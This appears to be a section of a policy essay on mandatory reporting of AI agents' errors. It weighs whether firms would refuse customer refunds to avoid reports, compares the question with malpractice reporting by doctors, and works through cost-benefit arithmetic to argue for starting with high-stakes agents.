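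### Whether firms would stop paying

The most serious objection to making firms report refunds is that they will grant fewer of them. If every refund required a report costing $253, giving a customer $40 would cost the shop $293. Few customers will sue over $40, so the shop could save money by refusing. The customer would lose out, and the error would be missing from the figures the rule was meant to improve.

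A reporting threshold would concentrate this pressure on a single payment. Suppose the shop has to report after 100 refunds and expects the resulting investigation to cost it $50,000. The hundredth refund then costs the shop $50,040, so the manager who has to approve it has a strong reason to find fault with the customer's claim.

American doctors face a similar choice. The National Practitioner Data Bank records malpractice payments, so a doctor who might otherwise settle a weak claim has a reason to fight it. Doctors also worry about what happens to reports of their mistakes. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from use in lawsuits. The survey didn't cover payments, and the answers were doctors' predictions of their own behaviour.

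An organization can also disclose an error and pay for it. Some hospitals, including the University of Michigan's, tell patients about errors and offer them compensation. But telling an injured patient is different from adding to a permanent record about a doctor. Disclosure is easier for the shop than for the doctor, since a report of 400 double charges needn't name any employee.

The best answer to the objection is to count errors instead of payments. If the duty to report begins when a customer complains, the shop saves $40 by refusing a refund but still has to count the error. The US order on driverless-car crashes already works this way. The shop could list disputed complaints separately, so that it can comply without admitting fault.

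The firm would then have a reason to avoid hearing about mistakes. It could hide its complaints form or tell staff not to write down the causes of errors. Wei and Heim cite evidence that firms sometimes keep fewer records when they fear the records will be used against them in court, and that workers report less internally when a government rule requires reports that identify the workers. Random checks of the agent's orders would also help with this.

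Even if some firms refused more refunds, the rule could do more good than harm. Suppose it led the shop to refuse one refund in ten, so that forty customers lost a total of $1,600. If the fault could cause a $10 million failure elsewhere, the report would make up for those losses by reducing the chance of that failure by just 0.016 percentage points.

But most faults could never do that much damage. If only one in 1,000 could, and firms refused as many refunds for each of the others, customers would lose $1.6 million for every dangerous fault. To offset that loss, reporting would have to cut the chance of the $10 million failure by 16 percentage points, before counting the cost of the reports. That would be hard to achieve with a rule covering every kind of AI error, which is a good reason to begin with agents that can move money, order medicine or delete important records.
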